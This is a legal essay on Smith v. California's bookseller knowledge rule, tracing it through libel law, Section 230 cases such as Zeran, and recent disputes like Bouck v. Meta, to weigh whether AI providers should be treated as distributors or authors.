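# The bookseller knowledge rule of Smith v. California as a model for AI provider liability

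## What did the Supreme Court decide in Smith v. California?

In *Smith v. California* (1959), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a city cannot punish a bookseller for stocking an obscene book without proof that he knew what was in it. A company that offers an AI system is in a similar position to the bookseller because it puts out far more words than its staff could read. The Free Speech Center's *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI* argues that AI developers, unlike newspapers, can't check every sentence before it goes out, so the threat of lawsuits may chill even more speech. The article relies on a later libel case, *New York Times v. Sullivan*, but the Court had already worked out much of the reasoning in *Smith*.

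*Smith* was a criminal obscenity case, and the legal term that matters most in it is scienter, the knowledge or other guilty state of mind that a law requires before it punishes someone or makes them pay. Strict liability requires no proof of knowledge, intent or carelessness, only proof that the forbidden thing happened. Negligence is failure to take the care that a reasonable person or company would take, and a person can be negligent without knowing that anything was wrong. Defamation, which was not at issue in *Smith*, is a damaging false statement of fact about someone, made to a third party. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Can AI Defame?* (2023) adds that the person suing must show some fault, which may be negligence, recklessness or "actual malice" (knowing that the statement was false, or recklessly disregarding whether it was).

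### The bookshop and the ordinance

Eleazar Smith was 72 and ran a bookshop in Los Angeles. According to the Free Speech Center's *Smith v. California (1959)*, a court sentenced him in 1956 to 30 days in jail over a pulp novel he had never read, Mark Tryon's *Sweeter Than Life*, about a ruthless lesbian businesswoman.

Smith was charged with possession under a city ordinance that made it a crime to have any "obscene or indecent" writing in a long list of places, including schools, public toilets, pool halls, and any business that sold ice cream, candy, magazines or books. The courts read California's existing statewide obscenity statute as requiring scienter, but the ordinance had no such requirement, so prosecutors did not have to show that Smith knew what the novel contained, or even that he meant to sell it.

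In *People v. Smith* (1958), a California appellate panel upheld the conviction by two votes to one. Judge David, writing for the majority, reasoned that people who sell a class of goods have the first and best chance to learn what is wrong with them. The judge noted that many laws punish mere possession of things such as machine guns, counterfeit coin and bird nets, and that legislatures had long put the duty to know on whoever held filthy or dangerous articles. "So with books," David wrote, meaning that a bookseller could not escape liability by remaining ignorant.

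Judge Swain dissented, mainly on the ground that state law already occupied the field and left the city no room to legislate. Swain also observed that booksellers usually ordered from publishers' advertisements, with no chance to read the books beforehand. Swain would have kept the state's requirement of "knowledge or notice", and defined notice as knowing facts that would lead a reasonable and prudent person to inquire into the contents. This definition covers more than receiving a complaint, since a lurid cover could also give a bookseller notice.

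### Brennan's argument

Justice William Brennan, writing for the Supreme Court, assumed without deciding that the novel was obscene. Two years earlier, in *Roth v. United States*, the Court had held that the Constitution does not protect obscenity. Smith's case therefore seemed weak, because the ordinance punished a bookseller only if there was an obscene book in the shop, and so did not appear to threaten anyone's freedom of speech.

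Brennan's answer depends on how the law would affect the other books in the shop. He conceded that states may generally create crimes that don't require scienter. But he cited cases in which the Court had struck down otherwise ordinary legal devices because, when applied to speech, they made people afraid to speak. In one, a state had made taxpayers prove that they deserved an exemption, in a way that tended to make them censor themselves. In another, which Brennan thought very relevant, a state required its employees to swear they had never belonged to subversive organizations, with no exception for people who had joined without knowing what the organization was.

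The Court then predicted how booksellers would respond. A bookseller who can go to jail for a book he has not read will tend to sell only the books he has inspected. He can inspect only so many, so he will stop selling the rest, nearly all of which are lawful. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a shop carries 3,000 titles, three of them obscene, and the owner can read 200 in a year. The safe course is to stock only those 200. The city has then removed the three obscene books, along with nearly 2,800 lawful ones that it could never have banned directly.

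Lawyers now call this a chilling effect, in which a penalty aimed at unprotected speech also deters protected speech. Brennan was at least as concerned for readers as for Smith, writing that the bookseller's burden "would become the public's burden". It made no difference that a bookseller rather than a government censor would remove the books, because the state had forced the bookseller to do it.

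Brennan's prediction is plausible, but he cited no evidence that Los Angeles booksellers had thinned their stock. He made the argument conditional on the ordinance "fulfill[ing] its purpose", and in a footnote he acknowledged that scholars had criticized the idea that strict criminal liability makes people more careful. If booksellers ignore the ordinance, lawful books will stay on the shelves, but the ordinance will also do little to remove obscene ones.

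Brennan rejected California's argument that, without strict liability, pornographers would simply swear they had never looked inside the books they sold. He reasoned that courts regularly determine a defendant's state of mind, and that this doesn't require an eyewitness who saw the bookseller reading the book. The circumstances may show that he knew what it contained, even if he denies it.

The state's best analogy was to food sales, where a grocer can be guilty of selling adulterated food however careful he was, and even if he didn't know about it. Brennan agreed that the public interest in pure food is great enough to justify an absolute standard, and that nothing in the Constitution specifically prevents a state from making food distributors "the strictest censors of their merchandise". But the guarantees of free speech and a free press do prevent a state from doing this to booksellers.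 The distinction depends on what customers lose when sellers are too cautious, not on whether bad books are less harmful than bad meat. A grocer who throws out every doubtful tin deprives his customers of nothing they have a constitutional right to, but a bookseller who throws out every doubtful book deprives them of reading that the state has no power to take away.

### What the Court left open

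The holding is narrow. A state may not eliminate "all mental elements" from the crime of stocking an obscene book. Having said so, Brennan listed what the U.S. Supreme Court was not deciding, and he was emphatic about it ("most definitely"):

- what sort of mental element would be enough to convict a bookseller;
- whether an honest mistake about whether the contents were legally obscene must be an excuse;
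- whether a state could in some circumstances require a bookseller to investigate further, or make him explain why he hadn't.

The Court did not make booksellers liable upon notice. Brennan objected that the ordinance reached sellers without "the slightest notice" of what their books were like, but he never said that a seller becomes liable once somebody complains. The opinion mentions no complaint to Smith, and the justices did not consider what effect one would have had. They held that a seller could not be punished without any knowledge of a book's contents, but they did not decide how much knowledge is enough or whether an accusing letter supplies it. The case also concerned a jail sentence and did not address lawsuits for money. The bookseller's part in libel law has its own history.

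### The other opinions

All nine justices voted to reverse the conviction, but they did not all agree that the Constitution requires scienter. Warren, Clark, Whittaker and Stewart joined Brennan's opinion, making a majority of five, and the other four justices each wrote separately. Ballotpedia's *Smith v. California (1959)* gives the vote as 9–0, and the Free Speech Center describes the decision as unanimous, but those descriptions apply only to the reversal.

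The decision was not fully unanimous, because Justice John Marshall Harlan concurred in part and dissented in part. He would not have reached the scienter question on the "meagre" material before the Court, and Brennan's generalities did not convince him. Brennan claimed that this ordinance would drive legitimate literature off the shelves, while one with some element of scienter would not. Harlan found that distinction "more dialectical than real". He also raised a point that Brennan did not address, which is that knowledge is easy to prove when a book is flagrantly obscene but may be very hard to prove when its character is debatable. The burden of a scienter rule on the state therefore depends on how much the state is trying to ban. Harlan would have reversed because the trial judge excluded all of Smith's evidence about community standards, and he would have sent the case back for a new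 trial.

Justice Hugo Black thought the ruling gave booksellers little protection. He believed that the First Amendment forbids this kind of censorship altogether, and he pointed out that a prison sentence burdens the press whether or not the bookseller knew. He added that if knowledge is as easy to prove as Brennan said, the ruling frees one bookseller but lets every city jail the others by adding a few words to its ordinance. This is a good objection. Brennan needed knowledge to be hard enough to prove that booksellers could feel safe, but easy enough that the state could still convict the guilty. His rule may well do both, since a seller who truly doesn't know is in a different position from one who pretends not to, but Brennan didn't show that it does.

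Justice Felix Frankfurter complained that the Court had required scienter without saying what it was. As he understood the decision, a bookseller need not read every book in his shop, but he cannot escape liability by "studious avoidance of knowledge" and run what Frankfurter called an "emporium for smut." The rule lay somewhere between those two points, and Frankfurter thought the Court should have indicated where. He added that a bookseller can be well aware of what a book is without having opened it. Justice William Douglas, who like Black would have protected the book itself, saw no harm in the scienter rule and perhaps some good, since it might make the people who patrolled bookstalls a little less highhanded.

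Shelby V. Hutchins was more hopeful than Black. In *Obscenity Law Imposing Strict Liability Declared Unconstitutional*, published soon afterwards in the Ohio State Law Journal, Hutchins expected prosecutors to pursue the real "smut" sellers, against whom evidence was easiest to find, and to leave legitimate booksellers alone. A random check of Ohio city codes found six, including those of Cleveland, Columbus and Cincinnati, that were open to the same challenge as the Los Angeles ordinance.

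### How later cases filled the gap

The Court left Frankfurter's question open in *Mishkin v. New York* (1966), when it reviewed the conviction of a man who had commissioned, published and sold pulp pornography. New York's highest court had read the state's statute to reach only people "in some manner aware of the character of the material". Brennan wrote for the majority that this requirement was sufficient, so the Court did not need to define the constitutional minimum. He repeated *Smith*'s reason for requiring scienter, to avoid self-censorship, and added a second, to compensate for the vagueness of the word "obscene".

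*Mishkin* also supports what Brennan had said about proof. The evidence of knowledge included the defendant's detailed instructions to his writers, his efforts to hide his role, the covers and titles, the large number of books, and their exorbitant prices. He was hardly an unwitting bookseller, though, so the case is weak evidence of how the rule works for somebody like Smith.

The Court then agreed to hear two cases on what scienter requires but decided them on other grounds, as Harlan noted in his dissent in *Redrup v. New York*. *Ginsberg v. New York* (1968) bore more directly on the question about investigating. It concerned a law against selling sexual material to anyone under 17, which defined "knowingly" to include having "reason to know", or grounds for belief that called for further inspection. The Court upheld the law by assuming that the legislature had adopted the narrower reading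 from *Mishkin*, that the seller must be in some manner aware of the material's character, and it again declined to define the minimum scienter required. The statute excused an honest mistake only about the buyer's age, and only if the seller had made a reasonable attempt to find it out.

In *Hamling v. United States* (1974), the U.S. Supreme Court settled one of the questions from 1959 by holding that an honest mistake about whether material is legally obscene is no excuse. The defendants had mailed an obscene brochure and argued that the government had to prove they knew it was obscene. The Court held that a defendant need only know the contents of the material and its "character and nature", not its legal status. Otherwise, anyone could escape by saying that he "had not brushed up on the law". The Court relied on *Rosen v. United States*, an 1896 decision about a sender who "knew or had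 notice" of what he was mailing. Notice there means awareness of the contents, not a warning from someone else that the contents are illegal.

*Counterman v. Colorado* (2023) extended *Smith*'s reasoning from obscenity to threats. Billy Counterman sent hundreds of Facebook messages to a musician who never replied, and a Colorado jury convicted him of stalking. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that whether words are a threat depends on what they convey to the recipient, but that the state must still prove something about the speaker's state of mind. Otherwise, people who fear an honest misjudgment, a court's mistake or legal bills will hold back lawful speech too. Criminal Legal News reports that the Court drew on *Smith* and *Hamling* for the parallel with obscenity.

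In Counterman v. Colorado, the Court chose recklessness as the required state of mind, meaning that the speaker consciously disregarded a substantial and unjustifiable risk that the words would cause harm. This standard falls between negligence and knowledge. Counterman wrote his own messages, so the ruling does not settle how much a seller of other people's books must know, but it does show that a court can take the fear of chilling speech into account without requiring actual knowledge. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing separately, thought recklessness was enough for this defendant but too low a standard for threats in general. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, in dissent, would have asked only how a reasonable listener who knew the context would take the words.

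## How did the bookseller rule become part of libel law and internet law?

Booksellers had some protection under the common law of libel long before *Smith* gave them protection under the Constitution. The rule that American courts now apply to those who distribute other people's words grew out of both. The common-law and constitutional rules overlap but have different requirements, and much of the later argument about the internet depends on which one a court has in mind.

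### The common-law rule

Under judge-made common law, anyone who repeated a libel had published it and was as liable as its author. Applied strictly, this rule would have ruined news vendors. In *Emmens v. Pottle* (1885), an English court found a vendor not liable for selling a newspaper that contained a libel because he didn't know about the libel, hadn't been careless in failing to know, and had no reason to think the paper was likely to contain one. Criminal law had a similar tradition. In *Smith*, the U.S. Supreme Court noted that common-law obscenity prosecutions had strictly required scienter, and it quoted a New Zealand opinion on how unreasonable it was to expect "so near an approach to omniscience" from booksellers.

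The American rule appears in § 581 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1977), a summary of case law by the American Law Institute that is not law but that courts often follow. Someone who only delivers or transmits another person's defamatory statement is liable only if he "knows or has reason to know of its defamatory character." This rule, called distributor liability, covers booksellers, newsstands and libraries. Authors, newspapers and book publishers count as publishers and get no such protection, because they write the statement or control what they publish.

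"Reason to know" is a less demanding standard than it may seem. The Restatement uses the phrase for people who already have information from which a reasonable person would infer the fact, and "should know" for people who had a duty to find out. A librarian therefore doesn't have to read the books in the library, but can't ignore a letter that identifies a page and explains convincingly why that page is false.

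The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, argues in a court brief that judges had been blurring the line between publishers and distributors for decades. In *Layne v. Tribune Co.* (1933), the Florida Supreme Court held that a newspaper that reprints a news service's story is liable only if it was negligent. A newspaper is normally a publisher, but the court accepted that a modern paper cannot verify every story that arrives by wire. Other states adopted this "wire service defense". In *Auvil v. CBS* (1992), a federal court protected local television stations that had relayed a *60 Minutes* report on a chemical used on apples. The apple growers who sued argued that the stations had a duty to check the program because they had the power to cut it, but the judge disagreed.

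In both cases, courts excused companies that had some editorial control. But the cases are of little help to a company that keeps repeating a story after learning it is false, which is the most important situation for liability after notice.

### How *Smith* reached civil libel

*Smith* became part of libel law through the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *New York Times Co. v. Sullivan* (1964). L. B. Sullivan, an elected official who supervised the police in Montgomery, Alabama, sued over a newspaper advertisement that made some false statements about police action against civil rights demonstrators. An Alabama jury awarded him $500,000. Under state law, the newspaper could escape liability only by proving that the advertisement was true.

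Justice Brennan, again writing for the Court, first reasoned that if a state cannot punish speech through a criminal statute, it cannot reach the same result through libel suits. Damages could be a greater threat than prosecution, since the jury had awarded a thousand times the maximum fine under Alabama's criminal libel statute. Citing *Smith*, he then wrote that a defense for honest mistakes was "no less essential" for the newspaper than proof of guilty knowledge had been for the bookseller. People who must guarantee every fact will withhold true statements they might be unable to prove in court.

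New York Times v. Sullivan stretched the reasoning of Smith v. California. Eleazar Smith did not know what was in the novel he stocked. The Times could read the advertisement it printed but did not know that parts of it were false. Justice Brennan treated the two kinds of ignorance as equivalent because he expected liability in either case to produce the same self-censorship.

Public officials suing for libel must now prove actual malice, the U.S. Supreme Court's term for a knowing or reckless falsehood. Later decisions extended the requirement to public figures such as celebrities. The test is hard to meet. The Times had stories in its own files that contradicted the advertisement, but the Court held that this didn't prove knowledge, because the people responsible for running the advertisement had to know themselves. Their failure to check the files was at most negligent.

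The Court allowed a lower standard for private people in *Gertz v. Robert Welch, Inc.* (1974). A magazine of the John Birch Society, an anti-communist group, had falsely called the lawyer Elmer Gertz a communist after he represented the family of a young man killed by a policeman. The Court held that states could set their own standard for private plaintiffs, provided they did not impose liability without fault. In practice, states usually require negligence. Private plaintiffs must still prove actual malice to win punitive damages, or to win any damages without proving an actual loss. In 1985 the Court relaxed this requirement for statements about purely private matters.

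None of these decisions, including *Smith*, adopted § 581 as a constitutional rule. A state law making bookshops liable for carelessly failing to inspect their stock might satisfy *Gertz*, but it would raise Brennan's concern in *Smith* that booksellers would sell only what they had read. The Court has never decided whether such a law would be constitutional. A complaint also doesn't always give the bookseller guilty knowledge. If a senator writes to a shop to say that a biography is false, the shop learns that the senator denies it, but this is well short of proof that the shop knew it was false.

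### From the bookshop to the bulletin board

The legal scholar Jeff Kosseff begins his history of internet law, *The Twenty-Six Words That Created the Internet* (2019), with two events in the fall of 1956. One was the sale that led to *Smith*, in which an undercover policeman bought an erotic novel at Smith's shop. The other was a broadcast by WDAY, a North Dakota station, in which a fringe Senate candidate accused a farmers' union of being controlled by communists. The union sued both the candidate and the station. Federal law had required WDAY to carry the speech uncensored, so the Supreme Court held in 1959 that the union could not sue the station for libel.

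Both cases concerned the rights of an intermediary rather than those of the author or speaker. Kosseff claims that they laid the groundwork for Section 230, the 1996 statute that protects online services, and eventually established the basic constitutional protections for distributors, including websites. He also argues that Congress had to pass the statute because those protections were too weak for services carrying huge amounts of other people's material.

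The history is persuasive, but Kosseff's summary of the rule is more specific than the First Amendment rule in *Smith*. He says courts limited liability to companies that "actually know or should know" the material is illegal. The wording about knowledge and reason to know comes from the common law, and courts later combined it with *Smith*.

A federal court in New York applied the bookseller rule to an online service in *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991). CompuServe sold access to discussion forums and databases. One forum carried *Rumorville USA*, a daily newsletter about journalism that an outside company wrote and uploaded. CompuServe had no opportunity to read it before subscribers could. The makers of a rival newsletter sued, saying that *Rumorville* had defamed them by, among other things, calling their business a scam. Judge Peter Leisure compared CompuServe to an electronic library and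 held that it could be liable only if it knew or had reason to know of the statements. CompuServe won because it neither knew nor had reason to know of them. Leisure cited *Smith* and described the knowledge requirement as "deeply rooted in the First Amendment," although the test he applied came from common law.

Prodigy, a competitor, lost on the same issue four years later. In October 1994 an anonymous user of its *Money Talk* bulletin board accused Stratton Oakmont, a brokerage firm, and its president of fraud. Prodigy advertised itself as a family service, and it had content guidelines, software that screened for offensive words, and "board leaders" who could delete messages. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), a New York trial judge held that this control made Prodigy a publisher. (The firm later became notorious for securities fraud, so the anonymous user may have been on to something.)

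The two decisions gave online services a reason not to moderate. CompuServe avoided liability because it hadn't reviewed the content it carried, while Prodigy, which had tried to keep its boards clean, faced a publisher's liability for everything on them. *Stratton Oakmont* came close to holding that an online service that screens some posts is answerable for all of them, even though under *Smith* a bookseller who inspects some of the stock does not become answerable for the rest.

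Congress responded the next year with Section 230. Under its central sentence, no online service or user "shall be treated as the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. Another part protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith. In their final report on the bill, legislators named *Stratton Oakmont* as a decision they meant to overrule. The central sentence does not mention distributors or address what happens when a service learns that a particular post is defamatory.

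### *Zeran* and the cost of a complaint

Kenneth Zeran's case raised that question. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia, an unknown person posted an advertisement on America Online (AOL) for "Naughty Oklahoma T-Shirts" with tasteless slogans about the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing. That person told buyers to call Zeran, who lived in Seattle and had nothing to do with the advertisement. Zeran received many abusive calls, including death threats, and complained to AOL. The company removed the message, but more appeared. A radio station then read the first message on air and urged listeners to call him.

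Zeran sued AOL for taking too long to remove the messages, refusing to post a retraction and failing to screen for similar ones later. He argued that Section 230 removed only publisher liability, so AOL was still liable as a distributor once he had complained. His case for liability after notice was sympathetic because AOL knew about the messages, he could show that he had nothing to do with them, and he had no realistic way to find their author.

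The Fourth Circuit federal appeals court ruled for AOL in *Zeran v. America Online* (1997). Chief Judge Wilkinson wrote the opinion. His textual argument was that libel law requires publication, so anyone liable for libel is in that sense a publisher. On this view, distributors are publishers held to a gentler standard, and a statute under which AOL is not a publisher also removes distributor liability.

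His practical argument extended Brennan's reasoning about defendants who don't know of unlawful content to those who have been notified of it. If notice creates liability, a service has to investigate each complaint quickly, judge whether the post is defamatory, and decide whether to risk a lawsuit by leaving it up. The service can be liable for keeping a post, but not for deleting one. Suppose it gets 1,000 complaints a week, 100 of them about real libels, and a proper check costs $200 (the figures are invented). Checking every complaint would cost $200,000. Deleting all 1,000 posts would cost almost nothing, but 900 of them would be lawful. Complaints are also free to send, so anyone could use them to get rid of a post they disliked. Notice liability would also discourage services from looking for defamatory posts, because knowing about them would create liability. According to EFF's *Zeran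 v. America Online, Inc*, the court feared that services would respond by severely restricting what people could post.

The incentive to remove material after a complaint is real, but booksellers have it too. A shop that gets an angry letter about one book loses little by dropping the title, and the common law has always accepted this. In *Smith*, the U.S. Supreme Court conceded that any criminal obscenity law will cause some self-censorship. *Zeran* differs in volume. The Fourth Circuit thought the number of posts would make the burden impossible, but it had no figures on how many complaints AOL would receive or how many would be unfounded. Congress accepted a notice system for copyright a year later, so it evidently didn't regard every such system as unworkable online.

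*Zeran* also interprets a statute, Section 230, and did not hold that the First Amendment forbids liability after notice. Congress could restore that liability by amending the statute, within whatever limits *Smith* and the libel cases impose. Kosseff quotes the law professor Jack Balkin, who similarly says that the statute's protection is a policy choice and not a constitutional requirement.

### Did distributor liability survive?

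Other courts mostly followed *Zeran*, though sometimes with reservations. In *Doe v. AOL* (2001), a mother sued AOL for failing to act on complaints about a subscriber who used its chat rooms to market sexual images of her 11-year-old son. The Florida Supreme Court accepted that she was relying on distributor liability under § 581 but ruled against her, four to three. The dissenters could not believe that Congress had meant to protect a company that knew of such conduct and did nothing.

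In California, an intermediate appeals court declined to follow *Zeran*, but the state's supreme court reversed that decision in *Barrett v. Rosenthal* (2006). Ilena Rosenthal, who ran an online discussion group, had reposted an article accusing a doctor of stalking. Another doctor, whom she had also criticized, told her that the article was false and asked her to take it down, but she refused. The argument about impossible burdens hardly applied to her, since she was an individual user and not a company with millions of posts. The supreme court protected her anyway, because the statute covers users as well as services. The court acknowledged "troubling consequences" but left it to Congress to address them.

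The argument against *Zeran* begins with what "publisher" meant in 1996, when Congress was reacting to *Stratton Oakmont*, which had contrasted "publisher" with "distributor." Congress could have named both if it had wanted to protect both. FindLaw's *Zeran v. AOL* criticizes the Fourth Circuit on this point. It also argues that the court was wrong to find a broad free-speech purpose in Section 230, because Congress put the section in a law meant to encourage the screening of adult material. A note in the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, *Batzel v. Smith/Barrett v. Rosenthal*, also argues that courts have generally misread the scope of the immunity.

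Justice Clarence Thomas took up this reading in 2020, in a statement about *Malwarebytes v. Enigma*, a case the Supreme Court had declined to hear. Thomas pointed out that the same 1996 act made it a crime to knowingly display obscene material to children, even if someone else had created it. He thought it would be odd for Congress to create liability for knowing distribution in one section and abolish it by implication in another. He also noted that Congress knew how to write a plain immunity, since the part of Section 230 on removing material provides that no service "shall be held liable." Thomas repeated his doubts in 2024, in a dissent joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch when the Court declined to hear a case against Snapchat's owner, but neither opinion changed the law.

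Thomas's reading fits the statute's text better, because Congress was responding to a decision that treated "publisher" and "distributor" as opposites. *Zeran* is more consistent with the statute's purpose. If services became liable for whatever their moderators discovered, moderating would again be riskier than not looking, which is the problem Congress passed the statute to fix. Lower courts have sided with *Zeran* for almost thirty years, and Congress has not changed the statute's central sentence.

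### *Babylon Bee v. Bonta*

A California law has given a federal appeals court a chance to revisit the question. AB 2655, enacted in September 2024, covers online platforms with at least a million users in the state. According to X Corp.'s *Answering Brief of Plaintiff-Appellee X Corp* (2026), platforms must let users report deceptive digitally altered media about candidates and officials, respond within 36 hours, and remove or label material that meets the statutory definition. Candidates and officials can sue if a platform doesn't act within 72 hours or if they disagree with its decision. The platform must also find and remove copies that are identical or "substantially similar" to something it has already removed, whether or not anyone reports them.

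X Corp., the video site Rumble, the satirical site The Babylon Bee and others sued over California's AB 2655. In the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025), Judge John Mendez held that Section 230 overrides the law and permanently barred California from enforcing it against X and Rumble. He did not decide their constitutional claims. Alliance Defending Freedom's *The Babylon Bee v. Bonta*, a web page by lawyers for several of the plaintiffs, makes this less clear by saying the court ruled AB 2655 unconstitutional. California appealed on September 19, 2025, after agreeing not to enforce AB 2655 against any online service that Section 230 covers, according to Alliance Defending Freedom's *Answering Brief of Appellees Rumble Inc., Rumble Canada Inc., The Babylon Bee* (2026).

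California argues on appeal that AB 2655 treats platforms as distributors because they have to act only on reported material. It compares them to a bookstore, which a state can forbid from knowingly selling child sexual abuse material. X Corp. replies that the law also covers platforms that act with reckless disregard, so it isn't limited to knowing distribution. This reply is weak because distributors at common law are liable when they merely have reason to know, which is easier to prove than recklessness. X Corp. also says that a ban on selling obscene books to minors concerns content that a court has already found unlawful. That wasn't true in *Smith*, where the courts judged the novel obscene only after the police had found it in the shop.

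X replies more convincingly that a platform has to decide within days, in the middle of an election, whether a reported video is deceptive and likely to harm a candidate. The Cato Institute similarly argues that waiting for a report only postpones the editorial judgment until after publication. But AB 2655 lets people sue for court orders, not for the damages that worried the judges in *Sullivan*. A platform that leaves a video up mainly risks the cost of a lawsuit and an order to remove it, unless it disobeys that order. That may still be enough to make deletion the easier choice.

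The Ninth Circuit has not decided whether Section 230 covers distributor liability, although X Corp. lists four other federal appeals courts that have held that it does. The judges could avoid the question again in the appeal over AB 2655, which appears to have still been undecided in early December 2026. In *Barnes v. Yahoo!* (2009), the same court held that removing other people's posts is something a publisher does, whatever the plaintiff calls the claim. Cecilia Barnes had asked Yahoo to take down fake profiles that her former boyfriend had posted. She could not sue Yahoo for carelessly leaving them up, but she could pursue a claim that she had relied on a Yahoo employee's promise to have them removed.

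## Is an AI provider a bookseller or an author?

Most of the defendants who relied on the bookseller rule were distributing words that somebody else had written, such as a novel, a newsletter or an anonymous post. A chatbot usually composes its answer when a user asks for it. An AI provider (the developer that trains a model, or the deployer that offers it to users) can truthfully say, as a bookseller can, that it didn't know what the text said, but it is much more involved in producing that text than a bookseller is.

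### Where the comparison holds

An AI provider most resembles a bookseller in the volume of material it handles. *Brief of Amicus Curiae Technology Law and Policy Clinic* (Musser, Wang and Karr, 2024), written for a Georgia libel case, cites OpenAI's estimate that ChatGPT had more than 200 million weekly users by 2024. With that many users, a company that had to guarantee every sentence would probably do what Brennan predicted of booksellers and refuse whole subjects, starting with named people, medicine and crime.

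The bookseller comparison is weakest on authorship. A language model writes by predicting the next words from the user's request and what it has written so far. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley, 2023) explains that a model can therefore make claims that appear nowhere in its training data. In one of the paper's examples, an older version of ChatGPT wrote that Mark Lemley had been found liable for misappropriating trade secrets, when he had only written academic articles about them.

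The analogy has a serious problem, because the bookseller rule has always left the author liable. If a shop sells a libelous biography, the victim can sue the biographer. Lemley had no separate author to sue, so if OpenAI counted as a distributor, nobody would have been answerable for that sentence until he happened to find it and complain.

A provider also has more options than a bookseller, who can only read a doubtful book or drop it. A provider can retrain the model, make it look up documents before it answers, filter its answers, or train it to decline when it is unsure. Liability might therefore lead to more accurate answers and not just fewer of them. That weakens Brennan's prediction but does not refute it, because refusing to answer is often the cheapest fix, and Henderson and his co-authors found no perfect technical one. They oppose both broad immunity and broad liability.

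Eleazar Smith sold books for a living, and the *New York Times* was paid to run the advertisement in *Sullivan*, but both won, so profit matters less than it might seem to. An AI provider knows as little as a bookseller about any particular sentence. The important difference is that the provider has much more control over the kinds of sentences its model produces.

### Developers, deployers and downloadable models

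AI providers differ in how much control they have over a model's output. OpenAI trains the model behind ChatGPT, writes its standing instructions and runs it on servers it controls, so it can change the model's future answers. Among providers, a developer in this position is the closest to an author.

A company that runs its help page on another firm's model has less control over the model than the firm that developed it. The company chooses the model, the instructions and perhaps the documents the model consults, but it usually can't retrain the model. It resembles the newspaper in *Layne* that printed a wire story. The company can still be careless itself, for instance by using a general-purpose chatbot to report on job applicants' criminal records without testing it.

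Other developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, for anyone to download. They don't see the outputs of the downloaded copies and can't filter them, and they can't recall the copies. If someone complains, the developer can fix the next version, but other people may run the old one for years. A rule that bases liability on the developer's knowledge of a particular false statement does little here, because the developer learns of the statement too late to stop it. It would make more sense to base any liability on the choices the developer made before release.

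### Does Section 230 cover generated text?

Many lawyers think Section 230 doesn't cover AI output. The statute covers only information that someone else provided, and anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information counts as its provider. A company whose system composes a sentence seems at least partly responsible for it. If Section 230 did cover AI output, the choice between "author" and "distributor" would hardly matter in a libel case, because *Zeran* would block the claim either way.

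Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested during oral argument in *Gonzalez v. Google* in 2023 that Section 230 does not protect AI-generated content. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote the statute, have said they didn't mean it to cover generative AI. A Senate bill that year to write this exclusion into the statute did not become law. On the other side, Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, writing for the law firm Katten, argue that generated content depends on what the user asks for, and that the tool works the same way whether or not the user's purpose is lawful.

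Output that quotes or summarizes a source is harder to classify. Suppose a local newspaper wrongly reports that a dentist lost her license. If a chatbot quotes the report word for word, it is passing on the newspaper's information, and Section 230 probably applies. If it turns the report into a fraud conviction, it has added a falsehood that the provider can't blame on the newspaper. A faithful paraphrase is less clear, because it repeats the newspaper's false claim in new words. Ninth Circuit courts ask whether a service "contributes materially" to what makes the content illegal, and that test favors protecting the paraphrase. But a court could also decide that writing the sentence was enough to make the provider a creator of the content.

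Henderson and his co-authors distinguish systems that only extract quotations from systems that write new text, and conclude that immunity depends on such technical details. Courts may soon have to consider those details. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026) describes two suits, by its count the eighth and ninth of their kind in the United States, which allege that AI summaries of published documents overstated the accusations those documents made.

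### *Bouck v. Meta*

A federal judge addressed AI-written text in *Bouck v. Meta* on March 24, 2026. The plaintiffs had seen advertisements on Facebook and Instagram in which well-known finance figures appeared to endorse investment groups. Scammers ran the groups and talked the plaintiffs into buying shares in a Chinese penny stock while selling their own. The price fell from $7.90 to 15 cents, and the plaintiffs say they lost more than $300 million.

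The plaintiffs alleged that the scammers had made the advertisements with Meta's own tools, including Advantage+ Creative, which uses generative AI to write text and produce images. In the ruling quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* (2026), Chief Judge Richard Seeborg relied partly on an experiment by a Reuters journalist. The journalist asked the tool for an advertisement about "making 10% weekly returns", and it added a pitch about escaping life "paycheck to paycheck" with a "proven system". Seeborg accepted that the tool needed the scammers' inspiration, "but that language is still the creation of Meta." He refused to dismiss the case under Section 230.

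On the same day, in *Suddeth v. Meta*, Seeborg held that Section 230 did protect Meta from plaintiffs who complained only that its algorithms had spread similar advertisements. Eric Goldman suggests in his blog post *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026) that *Bouck* could be read to mean that new text falls outside the statute while verbatim copying may not.

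Baran and her co-authors mistakenly place *Bouck v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026) in the Central District of California. Seeborg decided it in the US District Court for the Northern District of California, as the caption and docket number on the June 11 order show.

In that June order, Seeborg also dismissed the case without prejudice because a federal statute bars large securities class actions brought under state law. The plaintiffs had avoided Section 230 by arguing that Meta made the false statements, but that argument exposed their claims to this bar. The March ruling is weak authority because the case was dismissed, Seeborg was assuming that the allegations were true, and no jury or appeals court has tested his reasoning. *Forrest v. Meta*, a 2024 ruling on a similar theory, may be tested sooner because the parties are now exchanging evidence, according to American Banker's *Scam ads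 used a BofA exec. Now Meta faces the fallout*.

*Bouck* also raised *Smith*'s question of what counts as knowledge, because Meta could be liable for aiding the fraud only if it knew about it. Meta replied that software, not people, had reviewed the advertisements. Seeborg found this "confounding" and held that a jury could infer knowledge because such absurd advertisements had passed Meta's review. Goldman complains that the judge skipped the difficult question of when a machine "knows" something. Tushnet, in *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says* (2026), objects that the ruling penalizes Meta for reviewing advertisements automatically rather than not at all.

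The objection is a good one, because a bookseller who scans every book still hasn't read them, and if the scan counts as knowledge, he is safer without a scanner. But Seeborg limited his reasoning to advertisements that were ridiculous on their face, so it resembles Frankfurter's point that a bookseller can know the nature of a book without opening it.

### What depends on the label

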